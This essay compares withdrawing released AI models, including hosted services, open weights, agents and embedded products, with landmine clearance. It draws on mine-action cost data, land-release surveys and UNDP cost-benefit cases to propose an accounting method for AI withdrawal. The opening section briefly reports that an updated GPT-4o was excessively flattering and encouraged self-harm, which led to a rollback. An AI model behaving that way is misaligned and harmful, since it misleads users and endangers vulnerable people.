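# The cost of withdrawing AI capabilities after release, and what landmine clearance teaches about it

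## What withdrawing an AI capability means, and why compare it with clearing landmines

Withdrawing an AI capability means trying to end or reduce its use after its developer has released it. How hard this is depends largely on the form of the release, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that people reach through servers under the company's control. Outside testers found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, the company published gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads of it a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If a similar fault had turned up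 in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to use it, but it had no reliable way to stop the use of copies already on other people's machines.

Landmines pose an older version of this problem. An army can lay them quickly and cheaply, but removing them can take a country decades. Humanitarian organisations have worked on clearing them since 1988 and have built up cost records, survey methods and a standard for deciding when to stop looking. People planning to withdraw an AI capability face many of the same decisions with far less evidence and experience to guide them.

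### Terms

A release is any step that makes a capability available outside the organisation that built it, whether through hosted access, downloadable weights or a finished product. Withdrawal is the general term for attempts to undo a release. Delisting means no longer offering new copies or new access, while leaving existing copies as they are. Recall means getting copies that others hold returned, disabled or deleted. Remediation means removing or reducing a capability's hazards while leaving it in use, for instance by filtering its outputs.

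If Hugging Face took down gpt-oss-120b, that would be a delisting. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that delisting is a significant barrier to casual misusers. A motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

The AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, defines "recall" and "withdrawal" in its own way. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, a recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, or that aims at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so the legal term is close to delisting. The EU changed other parts of *Article 3* in 2026, but the marked-up text at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows these two definitions unchanged.

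The definitions of withdrawal and recall have gaps. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system other than in a personal, non-professional activity, so the definition of recall seems to exclude a hobbyist's copy at home. Both definitions also concern AI systems, whereas under the European Commission's *Article 93* the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "withdraw or recall the model". Article 3 does not specify what recalling a model would involve once strangers have its weights.

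### Who holds the off switch

A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or by a provider under contract, so the developer can restrict the model without shutting it down entirely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists blocking particular users, limiting how often people can query the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses and, as the most drastic option, shutting the model down. It also advises developers to take care where partner companies have access to the weights, since the developer may then no longer be the only party able to run the model.

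Each person who downloads an open-weight model can shut off only their own copy. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable on them. Users also make derivative models by further training, merging or compressing the original weights, and they share these with others, often across borders. Even a complete list of everyone who downloaded the original would therefore miss many of its derivatives.

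An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools and accounts, often for long periods without a person approving each step. Whoever runs the agent can end the program, whoever granted it accounts can revoke them, and if it depends on a hosted model, the model's developer can cut off access. O'Brien and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a developer restricts access. A company raises the hourly limit on queries to its model, which makes home-built agents practical for the first time, and soon a network of them is gathering trade secrets about computer chips for unknown people. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It can do this without knowing who operates the agents, but the limit would not have affected them if they had run on downloaded weights.

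An embedded component is a model or AI service inside another product, whose users may not know it is there. The product's maker can normally switch it off. The host of the underlying model may also be able to do so, without knowing what will stop working as a result. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), dependencies on an AI system often extend beyond the obvious integrations to safety-critical workflows and operating procedures, which may fail when someone removes the system. If the component is an open-weight model, the product inherits that model's flaws, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and the original developer cannot make the product's maker install a fix.

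One model can exist in all four forms at once. A company may host it, the public may download it, and agents and products may run on either version. Shutting down the hosted copy then deals with only part of the release.

### How mine clearance works

A landmine is an explosive charge in a metal, plastic or wooden casing, with a fuze that the victim sets off by pressure, a trip wire or some other trigger. Soldiers lay most mines by hand, though machines, artillery and aircraft can also spread them. Trained troops protecting a base or a bridge normally lay mines in a pattern, map them and mark the ground. But according to *A Guide to Mine Action* (2014), by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), armies lose or destroy the maps, and units in a hurry often leave none. Front lines move back and forth, leaving one layer of mines over another. Guerrillas place small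 numbers irregularly to disrupt a district, and floods and erosion move mines from where they were laid.

Destroying a mine is fairly simple once somebody has found it. According to GICHD's *A Guide to Land Release* (2011), the difficulty is finding out where the mines are, and deciding where to start and stop clearing when the boundaries are unclear. Deminers therefore waste much of their effort. In a 2004 study of 15 programmes, only two per cent of the 292 square kilometres they had physically cleared held mines or other explosive remnants. A single deminer covers between 5 and 150 square metres a day.

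Programmes therefore try to use cheap methods before expensive ones, in a process called land release. The first step is a non-technical survey, in which a team reads records, interviews local people and former fighters, and maps the suspected area without entering it. If the team finds too little evidence of mines, the programme stops treating the land as suspect and returns it to use.

Technical survey means physically examining part of what remains, with machines, dogs or detectors, to confirm a hazard or narrow its boundaries. In an example from GICHD, operators surveyed a suspected area 8 kilometres long by driving a flail, a machine that beats the ground, along lanes 25 metres apart. Nothing exploded, and the programme released the entire area without touching the ground between the lanes. Clearance itself, the last resort, means searching all of a defined area to a set depth and removing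 or destroying every hazard in it.

The land is then handed over to the people who will use it. By then the programme must have made "all reasonable effort", meaning that committing more resources would be unreasonable for the results expected. *Technical Note 07.11/03* of the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS) describes the end state as an area, and eventually a country, that no longer contains *known* contamination. Some risk remains, and somebody has to respond to this residual risk long after the main programme has closed. Berlin's police recorded the unexploded ordnance they disposed of each year from 1947 to 2011. In Belarus, disposal teams sometimes find munitions from the Napoleonic Wars.

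### What the two problems share

Laying a landmine or releasing an AI capability costs much less than removing it afterwards. A mine typically cost $3 to $15, and *Desk-AId* (2024) repeats an older estimate that removing one can cost up to 300 times as much as producing it. For AI, the cost of withdrawal should be compared with the cost of uploading a file or opening access, not with the cost of development. Developing a leading closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the developer pays that whether or not it releases the model. The gap between the costs of release and withdrawal is the cost asymmetry, and a ratio between them means little unless both costs are stated.

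Both fields have poor records of where the hazard went. Early estimates put up to 20 million mines in Afghanistan, but by 2014, with the great majority of affected areas dealt with, deminers had found around 610,000. Counts of AI models could be just as inaccurate. Casper and colleagues write that the spread and use of open weights are hard for researchers to track because there is no central point to monitor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, goes further and says that developers can no longer observe or trace a model's use once they have released its weights. A download count covers only one website and doesn't show how many copies survive or who has them.

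Whoever places the hazard seldom bears the whole cost of removing it. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention requires the state that controls mined land to clear it, regardless of who laid the mines. LMAC's *Guide for Land Release* (2023), from Lebanon's mine action centre, describes clearance as a potential drain on national resources and international aid.

There is less evidence on who bears the costs of withdrawing AI. *Ship it then apologize* (Information Matters, 2026), a commentary on the withdrawal of Anthropic's model Fable 5, argues that the costs fell on businesses that had just built products around the model and on subscribers who could not get a clean refund. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes a better-documented case. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefits from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had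 wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, when the algorithm was no longer in use, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Most of that harm came from using the system and should not be counted as a cost of withdrawal, but the families also bore the delay in repairing it.

### Where the comparison fails

Destroying a mine leaves one fewer, and deminers can finish clearing a field in peacetime because nobody is laying new mines behind them. A model's weights are files that people can easily copy, so deleting a million copies doesn't guarantee that fewer will exist next month.

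Models also have willing users. Some people make use of mines too (in some subsistence economies they collect ordnance for its scrap metal or explosives), but most people living near a minefield want it gone. Clearance gives them back usable land, whereas withdrawing a model takes something useful away. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own premises, work without an internet connection, adapt a model to languages that commercial developers neglect, and do safety research that requires access to a model's internals. The cost of withdrawal therefore includes lost use as well as labour, and people have legitimate reasons to keep their copies. O'Brien and colleagues favour partial restrictions where these are enough, because users may have come to depend on the model.

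Obsolescence reduces the danger from models more than the danger from mines. A mine of an obsolete design can still kill, but people tend to move on from a model when a better one appears, so use of the old model may fall even if nobody withdraws it. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. This is only modest evidence that users switch quickly, because the other five were older or less advanced. Somebody who wants an old model for a harmful purpose also has no need to switch to a newer one.

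The remaining difference, remote switching, is one of degree. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o without going near a user's computer, while deminers have to walk the ground, but some mines disarm themselves. During the Vietnam War, American forces scattered mines from the air that threatened advances by friendly troops, so designers developed mines that self-destruct or self-neutralise. The most common practice is still to lay simple mines by hand.

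Some of these differences make an AI capability easier to withdraw than mines are to clear, and others make it harder. The balance depends on how the model was released. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off remotely, and strangers have no copies unless the weights leak. When the weights are open, strangers hold copies that the developer can't switch off, so the comparison with mines probably makes withdrawal look easier than it is, at least until users lose interest.

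### Earlier comparisons

No published work seems to compare withdrawing AI capabilities with clearing landmines at any length. Research involving both AI and landmines tends to use machine learning to find mines. *Desk-AId*, for example, predicts mined areas from geographical data. Writing on AI strategy sometimes compares the race to build powerful systems to a minefield, but in that comparison the developers face mines they did not lay.

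The closest related idea is Frimpong's "AI debris", the institutional, social and technical remnants that keep influencing decisions after an organisation stops using an AI system. For example, staff may have lost the skills the system replaced, or its old risk scores may remain in client files as if they were facts. Frimpong compares this with decommissioning in aviation and medical devices, but objects that those fields deal with physically bounded systems, while an AI system runs through workflows, data and human judgement. The objection applies equally to the comparison with mines. Frimpong's evidence is also uneven. On Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, the other main case in the paper, Frimpong concedes that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected later hiring.

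The comparison with landmines can suggest which questions to ask about withdrawing an AI capability, and in what order: where the capability is, how anyone knows, how thoroughly they have searched, and who is responsible for whatever remains. But it is not evidence about AI, so estimates of the cost of recalling a model have to come from AI cases, not from the cost of clearing a mine.

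## Working out the cost of withdrawal against the cost of release

The best-known figures on landmine costs are about $3 to make a mine and $300 to $1,000 to remove one, a ratio of between 100 and 333. Doctors, journalists and researchers have repeated these figures for three decades, but the ratio varies enormously depending on which mine and field one picks. A similar ratio for AI would have the same weakness. It is more useful to copy the accounts that clearance programmes now keep.

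### Where the $3 and the $1,000 come from

In an early source, *The Land Mine Crisis*, Boutros-Ghali (1994), then UN Secretary-General, put the cost of clearance at $300 to $1,000 per mine, including training, support and logistics. He wrote that some mines cost less than $3 and that most antipersonnel mines cost less than $25. Clearing a $25 mine would cost 12 to 40 times its price, so the famous higher ratio depends on choosing the cheapest mines.

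A year later, Andersson, Palha da Sousa and Paredes (1995), in *Social cost of land mines in four countries*, gave the same figures in a medical journal, citing other publications. Their own survey of 32,904 households covered injuries and lost land, not the cost of clearance. *Landmine-Related Injuries, 1993-1996*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, then credited the $300 to $1,000 range to that paper and to *Hidden Killers*, a 1994 State Department report. The range is probably one estimate repeated across publications, though a reader who saw it in several places might take it for several findings. Neither Boutros-Ghali nor Andersson and colleagues show how it was calculated.

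The Christian Science Monitor's *UN, Nations Hit Potholes on Path To Land Mine Ban*, a 1995 news report, attributes to the UN both the range of $300 to $1,000 per mine and a claim that deminers neutralised 80,000 mines in 1993. Multiplying the two gives a bill of between $24 million and $80 million for the year. That range is very wide for an estimate calculated from a known budget and a known number of mines.

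The number of mines was often wrong as well. According to Landmine Monitor's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (1999), early estimates came to be accepted as fact because people kept reprinting them. In Kuwait, clearance after the Gulf War cost about $700 million. The early estimate of 7 million mines would make that $100 per mine, but the total turned out to be 1.7 million, so the same $700 million works out to about $412 per mine.

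### Paying by the square metre

Most of a deminer's work is the same whether or not the ground holds a mine. *The business of land-mine clearing* (French, 2006) describes how deminers search where scrap metal makes a detector useless. The deminer lays a marked stick across a lane one metre wide, pushes a prod into the soil at a shallow angle every 5 centimetres along it, then moves forward 2.5 centimetres and starts again. A deminer may do this for weeks without finding anything.

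The natural unit of cost is therefore the square metre. French reports costs of $2 to $39 per square metre, depending on the country, terrain, climate and operator. Marsh (2005), in *How Can Economists Help Clear Landmines and Unexploded Ordnance?*, writes that they often reached $10. The cost per mine follows from a simple formula:

cost per mine = cost per square metre × square metres searched per mine

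Suppose searching costs $2 per square metre. In a field with one mine every 100 square metres, each mine costs $200 to find. If there is one every 5,000 square metres, each costs $10,000, although the deminers work in the same way for the same pay.

GICHD's *Operational Efficiency in Mine Action* (2023) reports that deminers in Afghanistan cleared an average of 2,702 square metres for each antipersonnel mine they found and 71,679 for each anti-vehicle mine. The second figure is larger because armies spread anti-vehicle mines thinly over large areas. At the study's average Afghan price of $1.48 per square metre, that works out at roughly $4,000 for each antipersonnel mine and $106,000 for each anti-vehicle mine.

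A high cost per mine doesn't mean the work was a waste, either. Landmine Monitor describes a village in Mozambique that all of its roughly 10,000 inhabitants had abandoned because they believed it was mined. In 1996 the charity Norwegian People's Aid spent three months clearing it and found four mines. The cost per mine was very high, but those four mines had kept the whole village from their homes.

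### What clearance cost between 2015 and 2019

The GICHD study is a much better source than the 1994 range. It uses data for 2015 to 2019 from national authorities and operators, including records of 10,121 task sites in 17 countries. On average, releasing a square metre of land by any method cost $1.20, clearing a square metre cost $4.00, and finding an item of explosive ordnance cost $2,504. These averages exclude Colombia, whose very high costs would have distorted them. Explosive ordnance includes unexploded shells and cluster munitions as well as mines.

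Releasing land costs less where most of it can be released by survey, without clearance. Angola cleared only 4 per cent of the land it released, and its costs were $0.32 per square metre released and $7.88 per square metre cleared. Anyone quoting a cost per square metre has to specify whether it is for land released or land cleared.

The table shows five of the countries in GICHD's results, in order of cost per item.

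| Country | Cost per m² cleared | m² cleared per item found | Cost per item found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sri Lanka | $3.65 | 76 | $274 |
| Cambodia | $0.37 | 1,830 | $678 |
| Lebanon | $10.65 | 252 | $2,204 |
| Croatia | $1.23 | 10,897 | $13,450 |
| Colombia | $101.85 | 1,784 | $177,920 |

Clearing a square metre in Croatia cost a third of what it did in Sri Lanka, but finding an item cost 49 times as much. Croatia's programme was nearing its end, and its deminers were searching difficult terrain for the few mines left. In Colombia both costs were high. Armed groups had planted homemade devices that are hard to detect, often in remote and overgrown places, and clearance teams sometimes needed guards. Colombia was also still paying to set up its programme, and its cost per square metre released fell from $79 in 2017 to $20 in 2019.

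GICHD's researchers visited Cambodia and Lebanon to find out why clearance costs differed so much between them. A deminer earned $279 a month in Cambodia and $1,363 in Lebanon. For every nine deminers, Cambodian operators employed three support staff and Lebanese operators five, partly because Lebanon required dedicated medics, while one of the main Cambodian operators trained deminers as medics. GICHD's *Operational Efficiency in Mine Action Annexes* (2023) also notes that parts of Lebanon have steep, rocky slopes where ordnance can be hidden between stones. Clearing a square metre cost 29 times as much in Lebanon as in Cambodia, but finding an explosive item cost only 3.3 times as much, because Lebanese teams searched far less land for each one.

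Wages explain only part of the variation in clearance costs. When GICHD compared deminers' salaries with clearance costs in ten countries, it found some evidence of a relationship but not an obvious one. The choice of method also affects cost. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Humanitarian Mine Action* (2000) reports that simple ground-clearing machines sped up clearance by 50 to 200 per cent and that dogs raised productivity by 100 to 1,000 per cent, but that many programmes had not adopted them. UN bodies, charities and national programmes had also resisted measuring productivity, partly because they objected to putting a price on lives and limbs, and this resistance probably helped keep slower methods in use.

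GICHD also measured how many deminer days it took to find each mine. At sites where most of the ordnance was mines, the median was 67.5 days per mine. A quarter of the results were 40 days or fewer, and three quarters were below 125. The highest was 7,348 days, more than three years' work for a team of ten. GICHD attributes the extreme cases to operators who expected a large pattern of mines and found only one or two. These figures understate the labour involved because they omit the roughly one third of sites where deminers found nothing, for which a figure per mine could not be calculated.

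The records still have gaps. Multiplying the first two columns of the table should give roughly the third, and for Cambodia and Croatia it does. For Tajikistan the same calculation gives about $40 per item, but GICHD reports $1,721. For Angola it gives about $3,000, but the reported figure is $9,042. GICHD warns that its sources did not all count in the same way and that nobody should rank countries on these numbers. Releasing a square metre in Thailand appears to cost $0.02 because the figure leaves out deminers' salaries, which come from the Defence Ministry's budget. The mine action centre could not supply the salary figures. An AI company would similarly underestimate the cost of withdrawing a capability if it left out its own engineers' time.

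### An equivalent account for AI

The first cost of an AI withdrawal is the survey to find out which versions, derivative models and products exist and who has them. This cost is mostly staff time, and much of it comes before anyone knows how many copies there are, so it belongs in the account as a lump sum rather than a price per copy.

Contacting holders is the entry that behaves most like searching ground. The developer pays for each attempt, whether or not the person still has the model or is willing to delete it. The mine formula carries over almost unchanged:

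cost per copy removed = cost per contact × contacts made per copy removed

If contacting a holder costs $20 and one in ten contacts leads to a deletion, each deletion costs $200. That cost is likely to rise as the work goes on, as it did with mine clearance in Croatia, because the cooperative holders respond first and the rest are harder to find or persuade. How contractors are paid also matters. GICHD points out that an operator paid to clear a fixed number of square metres has little incentive to check whether the land is hazardous. A contractor paid for each notice sent would have just as little reason to check whether the recipients still had the model.

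The next cost is removal. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, but a company may have to trace copies through backups and several servers, and confirming that it has found them all can take longer than deleting them. If the developer only asks for deletion and accepts the company's answer, removal costs little enough to include in the cost of contacting the company.

The fourth entry is the cost to legitimate users of replacing the model, which has no real counterpart in a minefield. Anyone who has built a product on the model must choose another, adapt the product to it and test the result, as businesses that had just built on Anthropic's Fable 5 found. Only the cost beyond what they would have spent anyway should count. That extra cost is small for a company that planned to change models next month, but may be large for one that expected to keep the same model for five years. It belongs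 in the account whether the developer, the product's maker or the customer pays it.

The last entry is harm from copies that the withdrawal does not reach. It needs its own line because, unlike the other entries, it is not money spent on the withdrawal.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has published a model's weights and now wants to withdraw them. Every number here is invented to show the method. Training the model cost $100 million. Publishing it cost $0.2 million, which covers preparing the files, writing the documentation and putting both online.

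| Entry | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Survey | lump sum | $1m |
| Contacting holders, including requests to delete | 50,000 × $20 | $1m |
| Replacing the model in products | 500 × $40,000 | $20m |
| Withdrawal cost | | $22m |
| Harm from copies never reached | separate line | unknown |

The cost asymmetry is the withdrawal cost divided by the release cost. If the release cost is the cost of publishing, the asymmetry is $22 million divided by $0.2 million, or 110. This falls within the well-known range for mines, but only because of the numbers chosen.

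Replacement accounts for $20 million of the $22 million, while doubling the price of a contact would add just $1 million. If the survey showed that 300 of the 500 products could safely keep the model, perhaps with a filter on its outputs, the developer would avoid $12 million of replacement and the asymmetry would fall to 50. Anyone making such an estimate should therefore check the number of dependent products before the price of a contact. Spending a second $1 million on the survey would be worthwhile if it spared more than 25 products from replacement.

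The example also gives a rough idea of what an off switch is worth. If the developer had hosted the model itself, it would have had customer records and could have cut off access directly, avoiding most of the $2 million for survey and contacts. The 500 products would still have needed another model, so hosting would have saved at most about a tenth of the total cost. The larger benefit would have been that no copies remained out of the developer's reach, provided the weights had not leaked.

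### Which release cost to use

Dividing the same $22 million by the $100 million cost of training gives an asymmetry of 0.22. Both figures are arithmetically correct, so a writer could quote 110 to make withdrawal sound ruinous or 0.22 to make it sound affordable.

The cost of publishing is the right comparison when deciding whether to release a model that already exists. The training cost is more useful for judging whether a withdrawal is large relative to the whole investment, and so whether a developer of that size could plausibly pay for it. The $22 million still matters alongside either ratio, because somebody has to budget for it.

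Even the narrower ratio can mislead. If the developer had spent another $1 million on testing before publication, its release cost would have risen to $1.2 million and the ratio would have fallen to about 18. Withdrawal would have been no cheaper unless the testing led the developer to change something about the release. A hobbyist who uploads a derivative model may spend almost nothing, which makes the ratio too large to be informative.

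This is less of a problem for the mine ratio, because each new mine costs someone about $3 or more. An extra copy of a model's weights costs close to nothing, and the person who makes it is usually not the developer, so a ratio per copy would be meaningless for open weights. We have to compare the total cost of the release with the total cost of the withdrawal.

Even for mines, the $3 figure covers only manufacture and not laying, although French notes that scattering mines over a large area takes only minutes. The clearance figure, by contrast, includes training and logistics. An AI estimate that includes staff time for withdrawal should also include it for release.

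### Copies that nobody reaches

Removing a mine costs $300 to $1,000, but mines that aren't cleared continue to cost money too. Andersson and colleagues found that the households they surveyed had lost livestock worth at least $6.5 million to mines, or nearly $200 per household. In Cambodia, 61 per cent of victims had gone into debt to pay for medical care. Boutros-Ghali calculated that a ten-year-old who loses a limb will need about 25 prostheses over a lifetime, costing about $3,125 in total, more than three times the highest estimate for clearing the mine. That figure excludes surgery and lost earnings.

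The same kind of loss is much harder to price for an AI model. Suppose that in the invented example 100,000 copies survive the withdrawal. If the average copy causes $1 of harm, the total is $100,000. If it causes $1,000, the total is $100 million, more than four times everything else in the account. An average is also a poor guide, since most copies would probably do no harm and a few might do a great deal. An estimate should subtract the harm that would have happened anyway because some misusers would have turned to a different model.

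Adding such a figure to the $22 million would make it harder to see which parts of the estimate can be checked. Leaving it out would be worse, because the cheapest withdrawal would then be one in which the developer made almost no effort. If the developer in the example contacted nobody, it would save $1 million and reduce its asymmetry from 110 to 105, but every holder would keep a copy. The separate line should give a range for the number of surviving copies, describe what they can do, and say how long they are likely to remain attractive to someone who wants to misuse them. A cost in dollars can follow if there is evidence for one.

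Published figures can fill in some of this account. Bengio and colleagues' estimate for developing a leading closed model roughly indicates the larger release cost. Download counts give a starting point for the number of contacts, although one person may download a model many times. The prices of survey, contact and replacement in the example are assumptions, which an organisation planning a real withdrawal could replace with figures from its own payroll, support and engineering records. Those records would not show how many copies of an open-weight model survive. If Tse and colleagues are right that developers cannot trace weights after release, nobody has measured that number, and the harm those copies will cause is even more uncertain.

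## Surveying the hazard and choosing what to withdraw first

A developer with several hazardous capabilities in use will seldom have the staff and money to withdraw them all at once. Mine clearance programmes have the same problem. They survey the land to find the mines, then compare the benefit of clearing each area with the cost. Programmes have made expensive mistakes at both steps, and economists have studied some of these mistakes closely.

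### Why survey comes before clearance

Only 2 per cent of the land cleared in the 2004 study held explosives, so deminers had searched about 286 square kilometres of clean ground. At the 2015–2019 average of $4.00 per square metre, searching that much ground would cost more than $1.1 billion. Programmes could not have avoided all of this work, because nobody knew in advance where the explosives were, but GICHD argues that they could have released significant areas through survey instead.

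A survey saves money if it costs less than the clearance it makes unnecessary. Suppose clearance costs $4 per square metre and a survey is likely to show that half of an area is safe. The survey is then likely to save money if it costs less than $2 per square metre surveyed.

Early mine counts were a poor guide to how much clearance was needed. Kuwait's was about four times the true number, and Egypt's may have been even further off. Egypt was said to have 23 million mines, more than any other country, until a survey suggested that officials had counted every kind of munition as a mine. Historical records pointed to about 2 million, but Landmine Monitor says nobody could confirm either number. A count of AI models could similarly overstate the hazard if it included every derivative model, since further training may have removed the hazardous capability from some of them.

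Surveys can also be badly wrong. *Landmines and Spatial Development* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou, 2023) compares records of 8,436 clearance operations in Mozambique with the three national surveys that had guided the work. It finds that 5,097 of the operations, or 60 per cent, dealt with hazards the surveys had missed, and that 2,118 suspected areas did not need clearance. The first survey, in 1993 and 1994, was especially rushed. Two teams of four people covered four northern provinces, together about the size of Italy, in less than six months. They listed one place as suspect because a motorcyclist had died nearby, although residents did not confirm the story. Another team visited in 2001 and found the place unaffected by mines.

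False alarms in a landmine survey waste money, but missed hazards are more dangerous because people may treat the land as safe. A developer surveying how a model is used should therefore not assume its first list is complete, and should keep a way for people to report uses it missed.

### How land moves from suspected to cleared

The international standards class hazardous land as "suspected" if the evidence of mines is indirect and "confirmed" if it is direct (Gray 2014, *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series*). A field that villagers avoid might be suspected, while one where a mine has exploded would normally be confirmed. The standards discourage surveyors from recording even a suspected area without credible information.

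The table lists the steps of land release from cheapest to most expensive, with each step's result and a possible equivalent for a model used in many products.

| Step | Work on land | Result | Equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk assessment | Check existing records and correct the database | A better list of suspected areas | Check contracts, software inventories and access logs |
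| Non-technical survey | Interview people and map the area without entering it | Land with no evidence of mines is cancelled | Ask product teams and customers, and cross off those who never used the model |
| Technical survey | Physically examine part of the area | The hazardous area is reduced | Test products to find out where the hazardous behaviour can occur |
| Clearance | Search all the ground that remains | Land is cleared | Remove, replace or disable the model wherever the hazard remains |

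In some countries, cancelling land requires only that a survey officer and a community representative sign a form stating that there is no evidence of mines. Others also require surveyors to record how long people have used the land, whether any sign of mines has appeared in that time, and whether the owner agrees with the cancellation. If a family has ploughed a field for ten years without finding anything, searching it with detectors would probably waste deminers' time.

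Gray advises programmes to report cancelled, reduced and cleared land separately, because a single total for "released" land can make correcting a database look like months of digging. GICHD notes that some organisations had claimed credit for releasing huge areas after surveys that never located the hazards precisely. Similarly, a company that says it has dealt with 500 products should state how many contained the model and how many were listed by mistake.

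The steps need not follow a fixed plan. Gray recommends redrawing boundaries and moving teams whenever better information arrives, including after clearance has begun. Survey results go out of date faster for AI than for minefields, because a cancelled field normally stays safe in peacetime, while a product team can add the model the day after telling a surveyor that it doesn't use it. The developer should therefore stop offering new copies or access before the survey starts, and date every answer.

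### What a cleared field is worth

Once a programme knows where the hazards are, it can work out which are worth clearing. UNDP's *A Study of Socio-Economic Approaches to Mine Action* (2001), which GICHD managed, works through the economics of that choice using cases from Laos and Mozambique. Most of the hazard in Laos is unexploded bombs, but the calculation is the same as for mines.

Suppose a hectare of Lao rice land costs $4,000 to clear. The first crop is worth $370, and its value rises by about 2 per cent a year. Over ten years, the crops and the value of the land come to just over $6,350. But the $4,000 has to be spent now, and most of the return comes years later, so the farmer would be better off putting the money in a bank account if it paid more than 6.95 per cent interest.

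Economists allow for this wait by discounting, which converts a future sum into its value today:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)^y

Here r is the yearly discount rate and y is the number of years. UNDP used 12 per cent, the minimum return that the Asian Development Bank accepted on its projects. At that rate, $100 due in ten years is worth about $32 today.

UNDP's full calculation adds the value of 20 years of crops to the value of the land at the end, then subtracts farming costs, spoilage and the household's labour. The result, in the second column of the table, is the most that clearance can cost and still be justified by its economic return.

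| Type of rice land | Value per hectare before clearance costs | Net gain if clearance costs $3,000 | Net gain if clearance costs $4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Irrigated | $7,524 | $4,524 | $3,524 |
| Rain-fed lowland | $3,540 | $540 | –$460 |
| Upland | $1,412 | –$1,588 | –$2,588 |

Clearance in Laos cost between $4,000 and $4,400 per hectare in 1999, and UNDP expected this to fall to perhaps $3,000 the following year. Irrigated land was worth clearing at any of these prices, and upland at none of them. Ordinary lowland was worth clearing only below $3,540 per hectare, which was close enough to these prices that small changes could reverse the decision. If a cleared field lay unused for a year, that limit fell to $3,210.

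The price of rice mattered even more. UNDP used the 1997 price of $177 per ton, but noted that by 1999 the price seemed to have fallen to as little as $112. Repeating the calculation at that price gives a cut-off of about $2,100, which is too low to justify clearing ordinary lowland even at the expected cost of $3,000. An estimate of the harm from an AI model is likely to be much less certain than the price of rice, so a decision close to the cut-off deserves little confidence.

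The same method gave a very different answer in Mozambique, where clearing a hectare cost about $7,000 but farmland would have justified spending at most $3,116, even with good seed and fertiliser. Most of the country had plenty of spare land, so another hectare added little, but women's time was scarcer. UNDP considered a village where mines blocked the nearest water and 40 women spent three and a half hours a day fetching it from elsewhere. Clearing the path would save each of them two hours a day. The extra crops they could grow would justify spending $9,711 on clearance, and counting the rest of their saved time would raise the figure to $16,171.

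Land below the cut-off still needs some protection. Gebrehiwot and Kara (2009), in *Economics of Landmines and Demining*, consider marking it, fencing it or moving people away. These measures resemble remediation of an AI capability when full withdrawal would cost too much. But states that have joined the Mine Ban Convention must clear all their mined areas within ten years or obtain an extension, so for them the economic calculation mainly affects the order of the work.

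### Putting a value on lives

UNDP's figures for farmland leave out deaths and injuries. Economists who included them initially valued a life by the victim's lost earnings. On that basis, according to Marsh, one study put the benefits of clearing Cambodia's mines at only 2 per cent of the costs, and another put the figure for Mozambique at 10 per cent.

Lost earnings are a poor measure of what people would give up to stay alive. Marsh describes a survey in north-east Thailand in which John Gibson and colleagues asked villagers to choose between two possible locations for their village, which differed in cash income and risk of death. If people would each give up $250 to reduce their risk of death by one in a thousand, a thousand of them would together pay $250,000 to prevent one expected death. This total is called the value of a statistical life. Gibson and colleagues found it to be $250,000,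 about 40 times a villager's lifetime earnings of $6,160.

Using the Thai figure multiplied the estimated benefits of clearing all of Cambodia by about 18, from 2 per cent of the costs to about 36 per cent, but the costs were still greater. Chiovelli and colleagues note that a later study, from 2010, found that the benefits of clearance in Cambodia exceeded the costs. They attribute such contradictions to different assumptions about the value of life and to the under-reporting of accidents.

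The number of lives saved is uncertain too. UNDP could not find a report that adequately showed how far clearance had reduced accidents. Casualties also fall because people learn which places to avoid and because refugees finish returning home. A fair test would compare cleared communities with similar ones that had received no help, but programmes would not withhold help to run it. A developer will have the same trouble after withdrawing a model. If reported misuse falls, that may be because users had already moved to something newer.

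### Roads, markets and partial clearance

Mines on a road harm even people who live far from it, because they can no longer use it to travel or trade. Chiovelli and colleagues tried to measure this effect in Mozambique, which went from heavily mined in 1992 to officially mine-free in 2015. Since there were few local economic statistics, they used satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic activity across 1,184 localities.

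Lights increased after clearance began, but not in the years before it or when deminers investigated a suspected area that turned out to be safe. This makes it less likely that deminers had just gone to places that were already growing.

Chiovelli and colleagues then calculated each locality's market access, which measures how many people it can reach and how cheaply. They treated a road, railway or track as blocked if there was a mined area within 100 metres of it. On this basis, the best route in 1992 from Maputo, the capital, to the town of Muabsa, 700 kilometres to the north, took more than four times as long as the best route in 2017.

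Planners might still have favoured places with good prospects, which would make clearance look more productive than it was. Chiovelli and colleagues therefore looked separately at hazards the national surveys had missed, because no national plan could have prioritised them. Better market access was still followed by more light. Overall, the effects through the transport network were twice as large as the local ones. Chiovelli and colleagues (2025) put this more strongly in the published version, writing that the network effects "dwarf" the direct effects.

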